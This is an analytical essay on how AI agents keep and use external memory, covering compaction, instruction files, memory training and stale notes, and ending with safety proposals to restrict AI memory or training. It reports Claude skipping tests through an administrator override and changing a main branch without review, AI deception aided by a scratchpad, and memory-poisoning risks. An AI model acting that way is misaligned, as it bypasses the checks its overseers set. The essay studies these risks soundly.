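Accounts of later models are more favourable. Anthropic gave three models the same compaction setup on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for obscure facts. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however large its compaction budget was, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Sonnet 4.5's flat results suggest that it had difficulty making progress from its own summaries. The Opus models may also be better at searching, but that alone would raise their scores at every budget. Sonnet 4.5 could still benefit from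 notes in another form, as access to a memory folder raised its accuracy on the related BrowseComp-Plus from 60.4% to 67.2%.

In *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (2026), Lance Martin of Anthropic describes a similar trend on a test in which a model answers a series of questions about a database and can write notes between them. Later Claude models did better, which Martin attributes to their skill at turning one experience into guidance for the next. He also found that agents performed worse when developers prescribed in advance what categories of memory to keep. Claude's first Pokémon knowledge base was restricted in this way because its sections were fixed.

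Cognition's view had changed by July 2026. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, says that earlier models could stay on a task for an hour at most. He says he left Claude Fable 5 working overnight and it made real progress for eight hours. Anthropic published the interview to promote the model, and Alberti doesn't mention notes. Fable 5 may have managed its memory better or made fewer mistakes that it needed to remember.

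### Whether instruction files help

Using an instruction file requires little memory skill from the model, because the file exists before the task begins and the harness loads it. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether agents do better with one. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had added an instruction file. Each task came from a real bug fix or new feature and counted as solved if the agent's code passed a set of tests.

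Four agents attempted each task three times, once with no instruction file, once with a file that the agent itself had generated using its recommended settings, and once with the developers' own file. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Agent and model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
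| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Agents scored about 4 points higher on average with the developers' files than with the model-written ones, a barely statistically significant difference. Neither kind was reliably better or worse than no file. On 300 further tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which uses popular projects without instruction files, agents solved an average of 48.8% with no file and 48.3% with a model-written one. The model-written files raised the cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. The developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

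The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which accounts for much of the extra cost. But descriptions of a project's layout did not help them find the relevant code sooner.

Most of what the model-written files contained was already available elsewhere in the project. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting all the other documentation and rerunning three of the four agents. The model-written files now improved results by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. Fable 5's short Pokémon notes were useful for the same reason, since they held information the model could not read off the screen.

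Stronger models did not write better instruction files. When GPT-5.2 or Sonnet 4.5 wrote the files for the two weaker models, results improved by 2% on SWE-bench Lite and worsened by 3% on the new tasks. There was probably little left to write down that would have helped, though it is also possible that writing such files takes a skill that strong models lack.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller study with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The agents had no context file, the whole file in the prompt, or a set of pages to consult when they chose. Success rates ranged from 52.9% to 58.8%, with no consistent advantage for any condition. But with only 17 tasks, the study would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time.

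Khatri also examined attempts that had failed only a few tests. One agent built a complete optimisation step but introduced a bug, and another chose the wrong approach to renewing a login. A file of facts about the project would not have prevented either failure.

On one project, however, the notes changed how Claude worked. The instruction file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude ran the full set 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67 and finished about 23% sooner. The comparison covers at most five tasks, so it is only suggestive.

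These studies provide little evidence about long projects, because every task was a single change to existing code and no agent had to rely on notes from its own earlier sessions.

### A recorded rule and a repeated error

*Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes building an app for concert fans with Claude, which could save lessons to files and read them at the start of each conversation. One feature was supposed to mark a show as live when it began. It never worked, because the database returned dates in a format the code did not expect, and nobody had tested the feature on the running server. The day after an evening of emergency fixes, Claude wrote a companion feature with the same fault and, in the same change, undid the repair to the first feature.

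Meiklejohn then added a rule to CLAUDE.md about checking that code works when it runs, not just that it looks correct. A few days later, users found that nothing happened when they tapped an album in the search results. Claude took about 90 seconds to trace the fault to a single word. It then added its fix to the main branch without waiting for the automated tests, even though the rule was meant to encourage such checks. Shortly afterwards, it changed the main branch again without a review.

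Claude had made two memory mistakes. It had not followed the rule Meiklejohn wrote down, and it had never written down the other lesson from the first incident, to wait for the tests. Meiklejohn also says that Claude saved a note against changing the main version directly, then changed it directly again in the same session. In his detailed account, however, Claude saved the note only after making the change.

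He counts zero mistakes that the memory system prevented, but he couldn't have observed a mistake that never happened. This is also one developer's experience with a Claude model he doesn't name. Still, his case contrasts with the AGENTS.md study, in which agents followed instructions well, and the kind of instruction may explain the difference. An agent about to install a package has an obvious reason to recall which tool to use, but it has less reason to recall a rule about checking its work, because that rule applies when it believes it has finished. The length of his CLAUDE.md, which had grown to more than 500 lines, may also have mattered, although Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear effect of length in files of up to about 2,000 words.

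Following notes more closely would not always help. Martin reports that Claude, playing Pokémon, started from a notes folder containing a wrong location and fell through the same trapdoor in all five attempts. A model needs to question bad rules as well as follow good ones, and an instruction to trust its notes more would make it less likely to question them.

A developer can prevent some of these errors without improving the model's memory. Common project-hosting services can block changes to the main version until the tests pass. But an administrator can override such a block, and Claude used an administrator's override to skip the tests. Without permission to override the block, Claude would have had to wait for the tests to pass, whatever its notes contained.

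### Developers who trained the skill in

In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that it described as its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI said the model had worked for more than 24 hours on some internal tasks. It did not publish results for the same model without this training, so the announcement doesn't show how much the training contributed to these long runs.

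*Training Composer for longer horizons*, a March 2026 post by Cassano and Rush at Cursor, describes a method called self-summarisation for training Composer, the coding model made by the code editor company. Composer compacts its own context during training, and RL rewards the whole attempt, including the summaries, much as in CompactionRL.

daily.dev's *Training Composer for longer horizons*, a summary of the post, gives the claimed effect. Compared with a carefully engineered prompt for writing summaries, the trained method cut the error caused by compaction by 50% and used a fifth of the tokens. An early version of Composer 2 also compiled the game Doom for an unusual type of processor. This took 170 turns, and several times the model reduced more than 100,000 tokens of context to about 1,000.

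The 50% reduction in compaction error may have had only a small effect on the final score. Aigazine reports that on one version of Cursor's own benchmark, Composer scored 47.9 with trained summaries and 46.7 with prompted ones. If "compaction error" means the points an agent loses by working from summaries instead of the full history, halving it gained 1.2 points, so the agent had lost only about 2.4 with prompted summaries. In CompactionRL, by comparison, memory training added about 2.6 to 3.9 points. Aigazine's figures are second-hand, but they suggest that an agent with a good summary prompt already loses few points on tasks of this length.

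In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude had become better at choosing what to remember "over several releases" and cited the BrowseComp scores as evidence, but it did not say what had caused the improvement. Gloaguen and colleagues write that developers now train their models to use the tools in their own harnesses. That training may have unintentionally included some memory training.

Commercial practice is good evidence that memory training helps, but weak evidence that models need it. A company with many users has reason to train for even a one-point gain, and shorter summaries also save money on every long session. Cassano and Rush give another motive, which is to get "training signal from trajectories much longer than the model's max context window". Training on these trajectories requires some way for the model to continue past the limit, and summaries provide one. Cursor would therefore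 have had a reason to include summaries in training even if Composer had already summarised well.

The case for training is stronger for projects much longer than these tests, because losses accumulate. Suppose each compaction has a 1% chance of dropping a given requirement. After 100 compactions, the requirement survives with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If training halves the chance of loss to 0.5%, that probability rises to about 61%. Aigazine reports that trained summaries had a larger advantage on a version of the benchmark labelled 40k than on the one labelled 80k. If those labels refer to context window size, the model had to summarise more often in the 40k version, and the result fits this pattern. A progress file or feature list could preserve the same requirement without any training, if the agent recorded it correctly and later sessions didn't change it.

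## Experiments that vary storage, instructions and training separately

Developers usually change several parts of an agent at once, training the model further, rewriting the prompts and perhaps adding a memory folder. To find out what each change contributed, a researcher would take one model and independently vary whether the agent has external memory, whether its instructions and harness are plain or improved, and whether the model has had memory training. These three choices give eight combinations.

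Let $Y(s,h,t)$ be the average score for one combination. Here $s$ is 1 if the agent has storage, $h$ is 1 if it has the improved harness, and $t$ is 1 if the model has had memory training. Otherwise they are 0. In a plain harness, storage alone is worth $Y(1,0,0) - Y(0,0,0)$, and training then adds $Y(1,0,1) - Y(1,0,0)$. The same training may be worth more or less in a better harness. Statisticians call that difference the interaction:

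$$I = [Y(1,1,1) - Y(1,1,0)] - [Y(1,0,1) - Y(1,0,0)]$$

If $I$ is zero, the gains from the harness and from training add up. If it is negative, the gains partly overlap. For example, code that removes duplicate notes reduces the benefit of training a model not to write them. If $I$ is positive, the model needs the better harness to make full use of its training.

The combinations without storage serve as controls for the others. If memory training also raises the score of an agent that has no notes, the training taught the model something besides memory. An improved harness can also raise that agent's score if it includes advice about the task.

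AutoMem and AgeMem, the system with six memory tools, each cover part of this grid. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), by Engram, a company that sells memory systems, describes models trained to read another agent's notes. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) includes a database test in which several Claude models kept notes under different instructions. All four also include a test of a model with no notes and no added training. The table lists which combinations with storage appear in their main results.

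| With storage | AutoMem | AgeMem | Engram | Anthropic's database test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harness, no added training | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Improved harness, no added training | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Plain harness, memory training | – | yes | – | – |
| Improved harness, memory training | yes | – | yes | – |

### AutoMem, one change at a time

At every step, Wu and colleagues' agent decides what to record about the result of its last action, looks things up in its files, and then acts. Each time Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the harness, the researchers tested the new version on the same game worlds as the old one and kept it only if the average score rose. They stopped at the fifth version for Crafter, the second for NetHack and the fourth for MiniHack, a set of eight shorter puzzle, navigation and combat tasks built on NetHack.

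Claude Opus 4.7 read many episodes and picked out good memory decisions, and a copy of the agent's model learned to imitate them. The agent's model had written all the examples itself, so Opus 4.7 selected them but wrote none of them. In the finished agent, the trained copy handles memory and the original model chooses the game actions. The training therefore could not directly change how the agent fights or explores, which makes the result easier to interpret than those of most memory training.

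The scores are percentages, with standard errors. The Crafter score is the share of 22 achievements the agent earned, the MiniHack score is the share of episodes it solved, and the NetHack score combines how deep it got in the dungeon with how experienced its character became.

| Agent | Crafter | MiniHack | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 16 steps only | 19.6 ± 3.5 | 2.5 ± 2.5 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
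| Last 16 steps, with written reasoning | 17.3 ± 2.7 | 10.0 ± 4.7 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Plain files | 25.0 ± 5.5 | 7.5 ± 4.2 | 0.42 ± 0.37 |
| Files and revised harness | 47.3 ± 2.1 | 27.5 ± 7.1 | 1.57 ± 0.35 |
| Files, revised harness and memory training | 51.4 ± 3.8 | 30.0 ± 7.3 | 1.85 ± 0.44 |

Storage alone helped only a little. Over ten episodes of Crafter, the agent with plain files earned 55 of a possible 220 achievements, while the agent that saw only its last 16 steps earned 43. On MiniHack, the agent with files solved three of 40 episodes, and an agent without files that reasoned in writing before acting solved four.

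Most of the improvement over plain files came from revisions to the harness, and the rest came from training. The revisions accounted for 22.3 of the 26.4 points gained on Crafter (84%), 89% of the gain on MiniHack and 80% on NetHack.

The gains from training are too small to distinguish from chance. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference on Crafter is $\sqrt{2.05^2 + 3.81^2} \approx 4.3$ points, slightly more than the 4.1 points that training added. On MiniHack, training added 2.5 points, or one more solved episode out of 40, with a standard error of about 10. On NetHack it added 0.28, with a standard error of 0.56. All the agents played the same worlds, so comparing them world by world might be more precise. These scores are consistent with training having no effect, but also with a ten-point improvement on Crafter.

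The harness gains are between two and four times their standard errors, so they are much more likely to be real. But some of what Opus 4.6 added was not about memory. For NetHack, it wrote a strategy file telling the agent to find the stairs and descend, and the score rewards depth. An agent with no notes would probably have benefited from the same advice. Testing the revised instructions without storage, $Y(0,1,0)$, would show how much of the 80 to 90% comes from better memory.

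Selection could also have inflated the harness gains. The researchers kept a revision when it scored higher on a fixed set of worlds. If they also used those worlds for the final scores, some revisions may have scored higher because they happened to suit those worlds. The same concern applies to the training, since Opus 4.7 tried several combinations of examples and settings and adjusted them after seeing how the agent played.

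Training changed the model's behaviour far more clearly than its scores. While recording the results of its actions, the untrained model made 0.84 writes per search on Crafter, 2.89 on MiniHack and 4.66 on NetHack. After training, the ratios were 0.39, 0.82 and 1.31. The revised harness already encouraged the model to check its files before adding to them, so the untrained model was following that advice poorly on MiniHack and NetHack. This is direct evidence that training can instil a memory habit that a prompt had failed to produce, but weaker evidence that the habit matters, because the scores changed so little.

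The revisions to the harness also cut redundant writes by 68 to 83% and searches that found nothing by 13 to 50%. The agent spent 32 to 65% less of its time stuck or pacing back and forth, which fits the idea that a cleaner map keeps it from re-exploring the same places.

The missing combination is training with the original harness, $Y(1,0,1)$. If the gains on Crafter simply added up, that agent would have scored $51.4 - 47.3 + 25.0 = 29.1$. If it had instead scored 40, training would have accounted for 15 of the 26.4 points gained (57%) when added first, but only 4.1 points (16%) when added after the harness revisions. The 80 to 90% share for the harness therefore depends partly on the order of the changes.

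AgeMem offers a hint about that combination, because its models trained with plain memory tools and gained more from the training than from the tools alone. Mem-α also reported a large gain from training with a fixed memory design. Perhaps training helps most when nobody has improved the harness, which would make $I$ negative. But AgeMem and Mem-α used smaller models than AutoMem and mostly different kinds of task, so the contrast could have other causes.

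Wu and colleagues also report that their finished agent scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 49.5% on Crafter, 27.5% on MiniHack and 2.0% on NetHack. But Opus 4.5 played in the benchmark's standard harness, without the files or the revisions. Testing whether a strong model needs the training less would require running Opus 4.5 in the revised harness. Carrying these gains over to other tasks would also take more work, because each game had its own harness and its own trained copy of the model.

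### Training a model that only reads notes

AutoMem's trained copy both wrote notes and looked them up, so its results can't show which of the two improved. Engram separated the two skills by training a model that never writes notes. Another agent, built on Claude Sonnet and Haiku, wrote the notes before training, and they stayed fixed throughout.

The models answered questions about three collections of documents. Qwen 3.8 27B worked on two of them: Engram's own internal workspace, and about 100 million tokens of emails, memos, legal documents and spreadsheets from an invented law firm. GLM-5.3-Flash worked on the third, the data warehouse of an invented office-supplies business, which had realistic inconsistencies in its identifiers and definitions.

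Engram illustrates the skill with a new engineer who asks which of two setup guides to follow. The notes record when one guide replaced the other and that some of the old steps still apply. An agent with this skill finds that entry, opens the current guide for the details, and tells the engineer which steps are out of date. It has to judge whether the notes are enough or it needs the original document.

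Training used GRPO and LoRA, with a reward that combined accuracy with a penalty for cost. It raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points. The baseline already had the notes and a prompt optimised by GEPA, so the experiment compares $Y(1,1,0)$ with $Y(1,1,1)$. This is some of the strongest evidence that training can add to what good instructions achieve, because a hand-written prompt would have been much easier to beat.

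Better use of notes may not explain all of the gain. The test questions were new, but they concerned the same collections as the training questions. The model could have learned where a law firm's documents tend to be, or how to query an inconsistent data warehouse, and either would help even an agent without notes. The trained model still beat the untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, so it had not just memorised their wording. But if the underlying documents stayed much the same, it could have benefited from knowing them.

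Training on the same questions without notes would separate these explanations. If the gains were as large as the headline 7 to 20 points, the model mainly learned to work with the documents, and if they were much smaller, it mainly learned to work with the notes. The headline gains alone can't separate the explanations, but the post has an appendix on training without notes.

The trained models also outperformed frontier models that had the same notes. Only the trained models had practised on those collections, which again complicates the comparison. Engram, which has a commercial reason to present training as worthwhile, says that training costs roughly 5 to 30% as much as building a good set of notes.

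Even a capable model may need practice at reading. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that agents often fail to act on what they have retrieved. In the harder tasks, one memory system gave the agent the correct, up-to-date value in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in only 30. Better retrieval barely changed this. Agents with a clean transcript of everything still ignored up to half the facts when a task involved several. The study was a pilot, so the exact rates are uncertain, but they indicate how much accuracy agents could gain by reading better, without any change to the notes.

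Reading and writing may also depend on different abilities. Letta, another company that sells agent memory, tested models from several developers on both. It found that skill at using memories is closely related to abilities that existing benchmarks measure, such as following instructions, while writing memories is "a fairly different task". If so, a model that is good at coding should read notes reasonably well, but its coding scores don't reliably predict how well it writes them. Engram's results don't show how well trained models write notes either, because its models only had to read them.

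### A database, a folder and a few sentences of advice

Anthropic's database test comes from the benchmark Continual Learning Bench (CL-Bench). Martin saw later Claude models improve on this kind of test. After each question, Claude receives the correct answer and can then write a note. Each question begins a new session, and only the notes folder carries over.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 and 박정환 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기*, give details of the results. The second is a summary on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, and it lists these average scores:

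| Model | Without notes | With notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

Storage helped far more on CL-Bench than in AutoMem's games, partly because CL-Bench gives the model the right answer after every question, which shows at once whether its method worked. A Crafter agent gets no such correction. The newest models gained less than Opus 5 because they started higher, and all three finished at about the same level. Further improvement may be limited, since no model can have useful notes on the first question.

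机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) describes how the notes changed from one model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about what had gone wrong. Opus 4.7 kept a single reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to finish the job consistently. Most of its entries gave a rule and how it knew the rule was right, along with earlier answers and warnings about mistakes.

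Anthropic then varied the instructions. When it told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 only that they had a memory folder, both improved substantially. It also added specific rules one at a time, and a rule to record only failures removed most of the benefit of having notes for both models. This makes sense because the structure of the database stays the same throughout the test, so queries that worked are worth recording too.

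The older Sonnet 4.6 often didn't open its notes at all, and it rarely tested its guesses. When Anthropic told it to read the notes before answering and then test its hypotheses explicitly, its score nearly doubled. Sonnet 5 read its notes first about nine times in ten without being told to, compared with less than half the time for Sonnet 4.6.

This is good evidence that instructions can be enough, at least for some failures. A short instruction made Sonnet 4.6 use notes and test a guess, so it evidently knew how to do both but lacked the habit. On a task with clear feedback and a short notes folder, a developer could supply that habit without changing the weights.

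The results for the newer models are harder to interpret, because Sonnet 5 may read its notes unprompted because of memory training or for some other reason. CL-Bench varies storage and instructions, but each model's training history is unknown, so its results can't fill the bottom half of the grid.

Another Anthropic test shows how much the instructions for writing matter. Several Claude agents read the contracts from a simulated company takeover and built a wiki (a set of linked pages) to be used later to write a legal brief. Their instructions didn't mention that the brief would depend heavily on contract terms. The agents wrote to one shared table of terms, overwrote each other's entries and left some terms out. The resulting brief covered 41 of the 57 facts the graders wanted.

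Claude then reviewed the failure, proposed new instructions and rebuilt the wiki. Under these instructions, a single agent wrote a page for each contract and quoted its terms word for word, and coverage rose. 机器之心 reports that Claude discovered by itself that the contract terms mattered. As with AutoMem's harness, however, it could do so only after seeing the first attempt's results.

### When searching the full record beats taking notes

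Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, argues that agents should keep a complete log and search it instead of taking notes. He claims that agents that query their own logs outperform specialised memory systems on all the major benchmarks, and that the advantage grows with the model's intelligence. He also claims that having a strong model review and reorganise its notes between sessions adds nothing. His post appears on the blog of Hatchery, a company in this field, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

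*MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests questions that a model can answer only by combining several records, such as whether all the conditions for a task still hold after a series of changes. All four memory systems tested did worse on these questions than BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. When the same answering model received exactly the records it needed, it was right 96% of the time. This suggests that the model could do the reasoning but the memory systems had failed to deliver the evidence.

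Anthropic's results favour combining search with a wiki that the model builds from the files. On 25 questions about some 350,000 company files, Opus 5 met 53% of the grading criteria with search alone, 48% with the wiki alone, and 61% with both. Another test had 24 questions about company takeovers, and more than half of the questions required information from several files. Opus 5 scored 87% on this test when it could consult a wiki and 73% with search alone. But when a single file usually contained the answer, the wiki brought no clear gain. In one case, Claude's wiki was 1.77 times as large as the documents it was supposed to condense.

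So whether notes are worth writing depends on what the agent will later need. Search will probably find a single fact, but a conclusion drawn from many records requires combining them, and notes let the agent do that once rather than every time it needs the conclusion. Poorer notes also do less harm when the agent can search a full log, though it needs enough judgement to search for the right thing.

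### The same weights in a different harness

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 98.6% in another. Poor note-taking alone can't explain the gap, because the better setup also preserved the model's earlier reasoning. Training also affects the comparison, even though both setups used the same weights, because Astra had practised in conditions like those of the better setup. Training Astra to carry its own notes forward might have closed part of the gap. OpenAI or ARC Prize could separate these effects by testing retained reasoning and automatic summaries one at a time, then repeating the tests with a model that had practised keeping its own notes.

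An earlier internal test at Anthropic, on complex search tasks, partly separated the effect of the memory tool from that of context editing, which clears old tool results out of the context window. Context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline. Adding the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%, which is about 8% better than context editing alone ($1.39/1.29 \approx 1.08$). Most of the benefit therefore came from clearing old tool results, which requires neither storage nor skill at keeping notes.

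A harness can also prevent the model from using good notes. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes Continual-ARC, a test in which puzzles come back after the agent has solved them. One agent framework had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but it selected six memory entries to show the model before it had seen the task. The right rule was among them on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. On the other 114, training the model to read notes better would not have helped unless the harness also let the model search the memory itself.

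### Notes that do worse than none

Bad notes can be worse than no notes, as the untrained model's notes were in Mem-α. This risk is greatest when the world changes after the agent writes a note.

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of this problem. An agent works through 160 tasks and stores which tool succeeded on each kind of task. The rules then change without warning, and the stored tool no longer works. In the phase after the change, an agent with no memory succeeded on 30.9% of tasks, while one that kept every entry active succeeded on 21.0%. The gap was almost the same when the tasks involved running real programs on files.

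Their explanation fits in one line. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the memory returns an outdated entry, $\eta$ the probability that the agent follows it, and $b$ the benefit of the entries that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good when

$$\xi\eta > b$$

Replacing the old entry after each new success left the score at 21.0% in this test. An agent that keeps choosing the old tool rarely discovers that another one works, so it has few new successes to record. TEPA, the researchers' own system, retires an entry when recent results contradict it. The agent can then try something else, and its success rate in the same phase was 95.0%.

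Fixed programs, not a language model, chose the tools in that experiment, which made the effects of each storage rule easy to isolate. A language model might notice after two failures that its note was wrong, or it might persist, as Claude did when it was wrong about the location of a Pokémon Center. The experiment shows that a full store can be worse than an empty one, but not how often that happens to a competent agent.

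Zhou and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answer questions about facts that had changed. It was right 58.3% of the time when the memory kept both old and new versions, and 89.0% when the new version replaced the old. TEPA did no better than simple replacement here, and its accuracy fell to 4% when a question required linking several facts. Retiring old entries therefore solves only part of the problem.

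In a third test, also run with fixed programs, the user's preferences reversed. An agent that kept every old preference active satisfied the new ones 13.8% of the time, against 83.7% for an agent with no memory, which could rely on the user's latest feedback. Across the whole test, even the most careful version of TEPA did not significantly outperform an agent with no memory. Memory can lower performance but not raise it when the current session already contains what the agent needs.

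Deleting or overwriting notes can also lose useful information. *AMBER* (2026) compares web agents that only add to their notes with agents that rewrite them at each step, as in MemAgent. When a website rejected an action, only 25.6% of the rewritten notes still contained the error message after two steps, and 0.8% after five. The agent that rewrote its notes repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for the agent that only added to them. Old notes remain useful here because a rejected action will probably stay invalid for the rest of the task, whereas in TEPA's tests the old note was the problem.

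A fixed rule therefore can't settle whether to keep or replace a note, because that depends on whether the fact is likely to change. Letting a model decide doesn't guarantee a good result either. *StaleBench* (2026) examines a method in which a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new statement and decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. The model deleted facts about people and things unrelated to the new statement. Afterwards, searches returned no version of 13.3% of the facts tested.

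A stronger writer can also make notes worse for the reader. In another of *StaleBench*'s comparisons, the larger of two models merged separate statements into short biographies, such as a list of every team a motorcycle racer had ridden for, with dates. Its entries were richer and arguably more accurate, but they averaged 332 characters, against 59 for the smaller model's, and left the reader more to sort through. The same reader answered 61.3% of questions correctly from the larger model's notes and 83.3% from the smaller model's. Its errors more often came from giving another item on the list, such as the racer's latest team when the question concerned an earlier period, than from using the outdated value, which caused few of them.

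The inequality suggests that making the agent more sceptical of all its notes isn't enough. Suppose an outdated note comes up in 30% of tasks and the agent follows it 80% of the time, losing 24 points, while correct notes gain it 20. If the agent trusts every note half as much, it loses 12 points and gains 10, so it is still worse off than with no memory. If it instead recognises two thirds of the outdated notes and ignores only those, it loses 8 points and keeps the full 20. An instruction to distrust notes can easily make the agent more sceptical in general. To recognise outdated notes, the agent must test them against what it sees or have a harness that records when each fact was last confirmed.

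## The arguments over which restriction is stronger

The experiments measure what storage and memory training add to an agent. Anyone who wants to keep agents from working alone for weeks needs the same measurements to judge how much an agent would lose without that storage or training. Several authors have proposed limiting what AI systems retain or how far ahead they can pursue a goal, though few had external memory specifically in mind.

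### Services that end and predictors that start afresh

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could surpass human ability as a collection of services, without any single agent that has its own goals. LessWrong's reference entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time, in contrast to an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely.

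Drexler lists ways to constrain such systems without understanding how they work internally. One, "checkpoint/restart to control information retention", restricts storage. A developer saves a system's state and later restores it, which discards whatever the system has picked up in between. Another, "focused curricula to train task specialists", restricts training, since a system that has practised only one job may lack the skills for others. Drexler doesn't rank the two. A bounded service can still have memory. For example, a service that translates an archive could keep a glossary for a month and still stop when the translation is finished.

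Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a stricter design called Scientist AI, which estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals. They argue that a system needs a persistent state to pursue a goal, because it must keep track of which goal it chose. Scientist AI therefore carries nothing over from one query to the next. For AI systems that do act, they suggest several safeguards, including restricting the system to a short planning horizon.

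*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same design, requires that training never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. This rule would probably exclude most memory training, which rewards an early note because of what happened later. Scientist AI would then lack both a memory store and the usual way of learning to use one.

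Other people could still restore the system's memory. The 2025 paper explains that the system becomes an agent if someone feeds its outputs and new observations into its next query. LawZero, the organisation developing the system, has an overview called *The Scientist AI*, in which Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues likewise write that surrounding code can easily make an ordinary language model goal-directed. They object to a state that persists between queries, but not to memory as an ability, which they count as part of the intelligence they want to increase.

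### Memory as a risk to manage

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) predicts that developers will add memory because agents that learn on the job will be worth more. Herd worries that what an agent records could change how it applies its values. For example, a note concluding that AI agents are a type of person could change whom the agent tries to help. He would like to prevent this kind of learning, but he thinks it is hard to separate from harmless learning, such as noting which folder to use for reports.

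Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* takes up Herd's concern and suggests partial limits on long-term memory. A developer could split the memory into independent banks, delete it periodically or run some copies of the model without it. Redwood Research expects some other measures, such as repeated audits, to reduce capability only slightly, but doesn't say the same of these limits.

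*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) discusses the risks of giving an agent a record of its own past. In one example, a household robot sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. Later, when the robot is baking, it walks into the neighbour's apartment for sugar because it never understood that the owner had asked permission. DeChant also fears that memory would help an agent deceive people, since to keep up a long deception the agent must track what it has done and what it has told others. He cites an experiment in which GPT-4 deceived about three times as often with a scratchpad for its reasoning as without one. This is weak evidence about external memory, because the scratchpad gave the model room to think as well as a record.

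*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a more recent proposal, mentions memory explicitly. It recommends "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the safest default, partly because attackers can plant false entries in memory and extract private ones. An agent under this rule would still store information, but less of it, and people could inspect or withdraw what it stored.

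None of these authors compares withholding storage with withholding memory training, and no one else seems to have done so in print. The three positions below are therefore reconstructions, and an author cited for a premise might not accept the conclusion.

### The argument for withholding the training

1. Long tasks require both a store and the skill to use it.
2. Anyone who can write code around a model can give it a store.
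3. A model acquires the skill reliably only through memory training.
4. Few people are able to do that training.

If all four hold, a short script would defeat a ban on storage, but a model without memory training would remain unskilled whatever anyone attached to it.

The claim that storage is easy to add has the most support. Anthropic's memory tool consists of six file operations, and converting Scientist AI into an agent would take little more than a loop.

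The claim about skill is more doubtful. Second Thoughts' *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component* gives one reason to think the skill is hard to supply. Human memory brings up facts that a person would not have known to look for, such as that the last service technician had trouble parking. With a folder of notes, somebody has to build this prompting into the harness or train the model to search without a cue.

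Herd also thought in April 2025 that memory systems were ready but agents could not yet direct them. He blamed the agents' general incompetence, not a lack of memory training, and Claude models have since kept compact notes in folders they control. His observation therefore shows that storage can be available before the skill to use it, but not that the skill has to come from memory training.

A developer also can't keep a model from learning a skill just by leaving out training aimed at it, since the model may acquire part of the skill from general ability or ordinary coding practice. The argument then shows only that leaving out this training removes the part of the skill the model would not have acquired anyway.

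How many people can do the training depends on who has the weights. The developer of a closed model controls every change to the model's weights, unless it sells fine-tuning as a service. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can train them further, so the restriction lasts only if that training is expensive or difficult.

### The argument for withholding the storage

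1. Without external memory, an agent can't recover a fact that has left its context window.
2. Skill at handling notes doesn't help an agent that has no notes.
3. An unskilled agent that has storage can still keep some useful notes.

These premises imply that lacking storage hurts an agent more than lacking skill. At step 800 of the Crafter game, a well-trained agent without storage might know that it should look up the iron, but it would have nowhere to look. An untrained agent with a cluttered file would at least have a chance of finding the line about the iron.

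The argument's weak point is the claim that skill is useless without notes. A harness can pass a summary from one context window to the next without a separate store, so an agent trained to summarise well would keep much of what it needs. The argument holds as stated only if the restriction also bans these summaries, which would stop the agent at the end of its first window. Similarly, a coding agent can leave reminders in the program it is writing, so removing all its storage would require wiping the project between sessions.

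The claim that unskilled notes are still useful is also questionable. The untrained model in Mem-α took poor notes, and a false entry in its notes kept Claude from crossing Mt. Moon.

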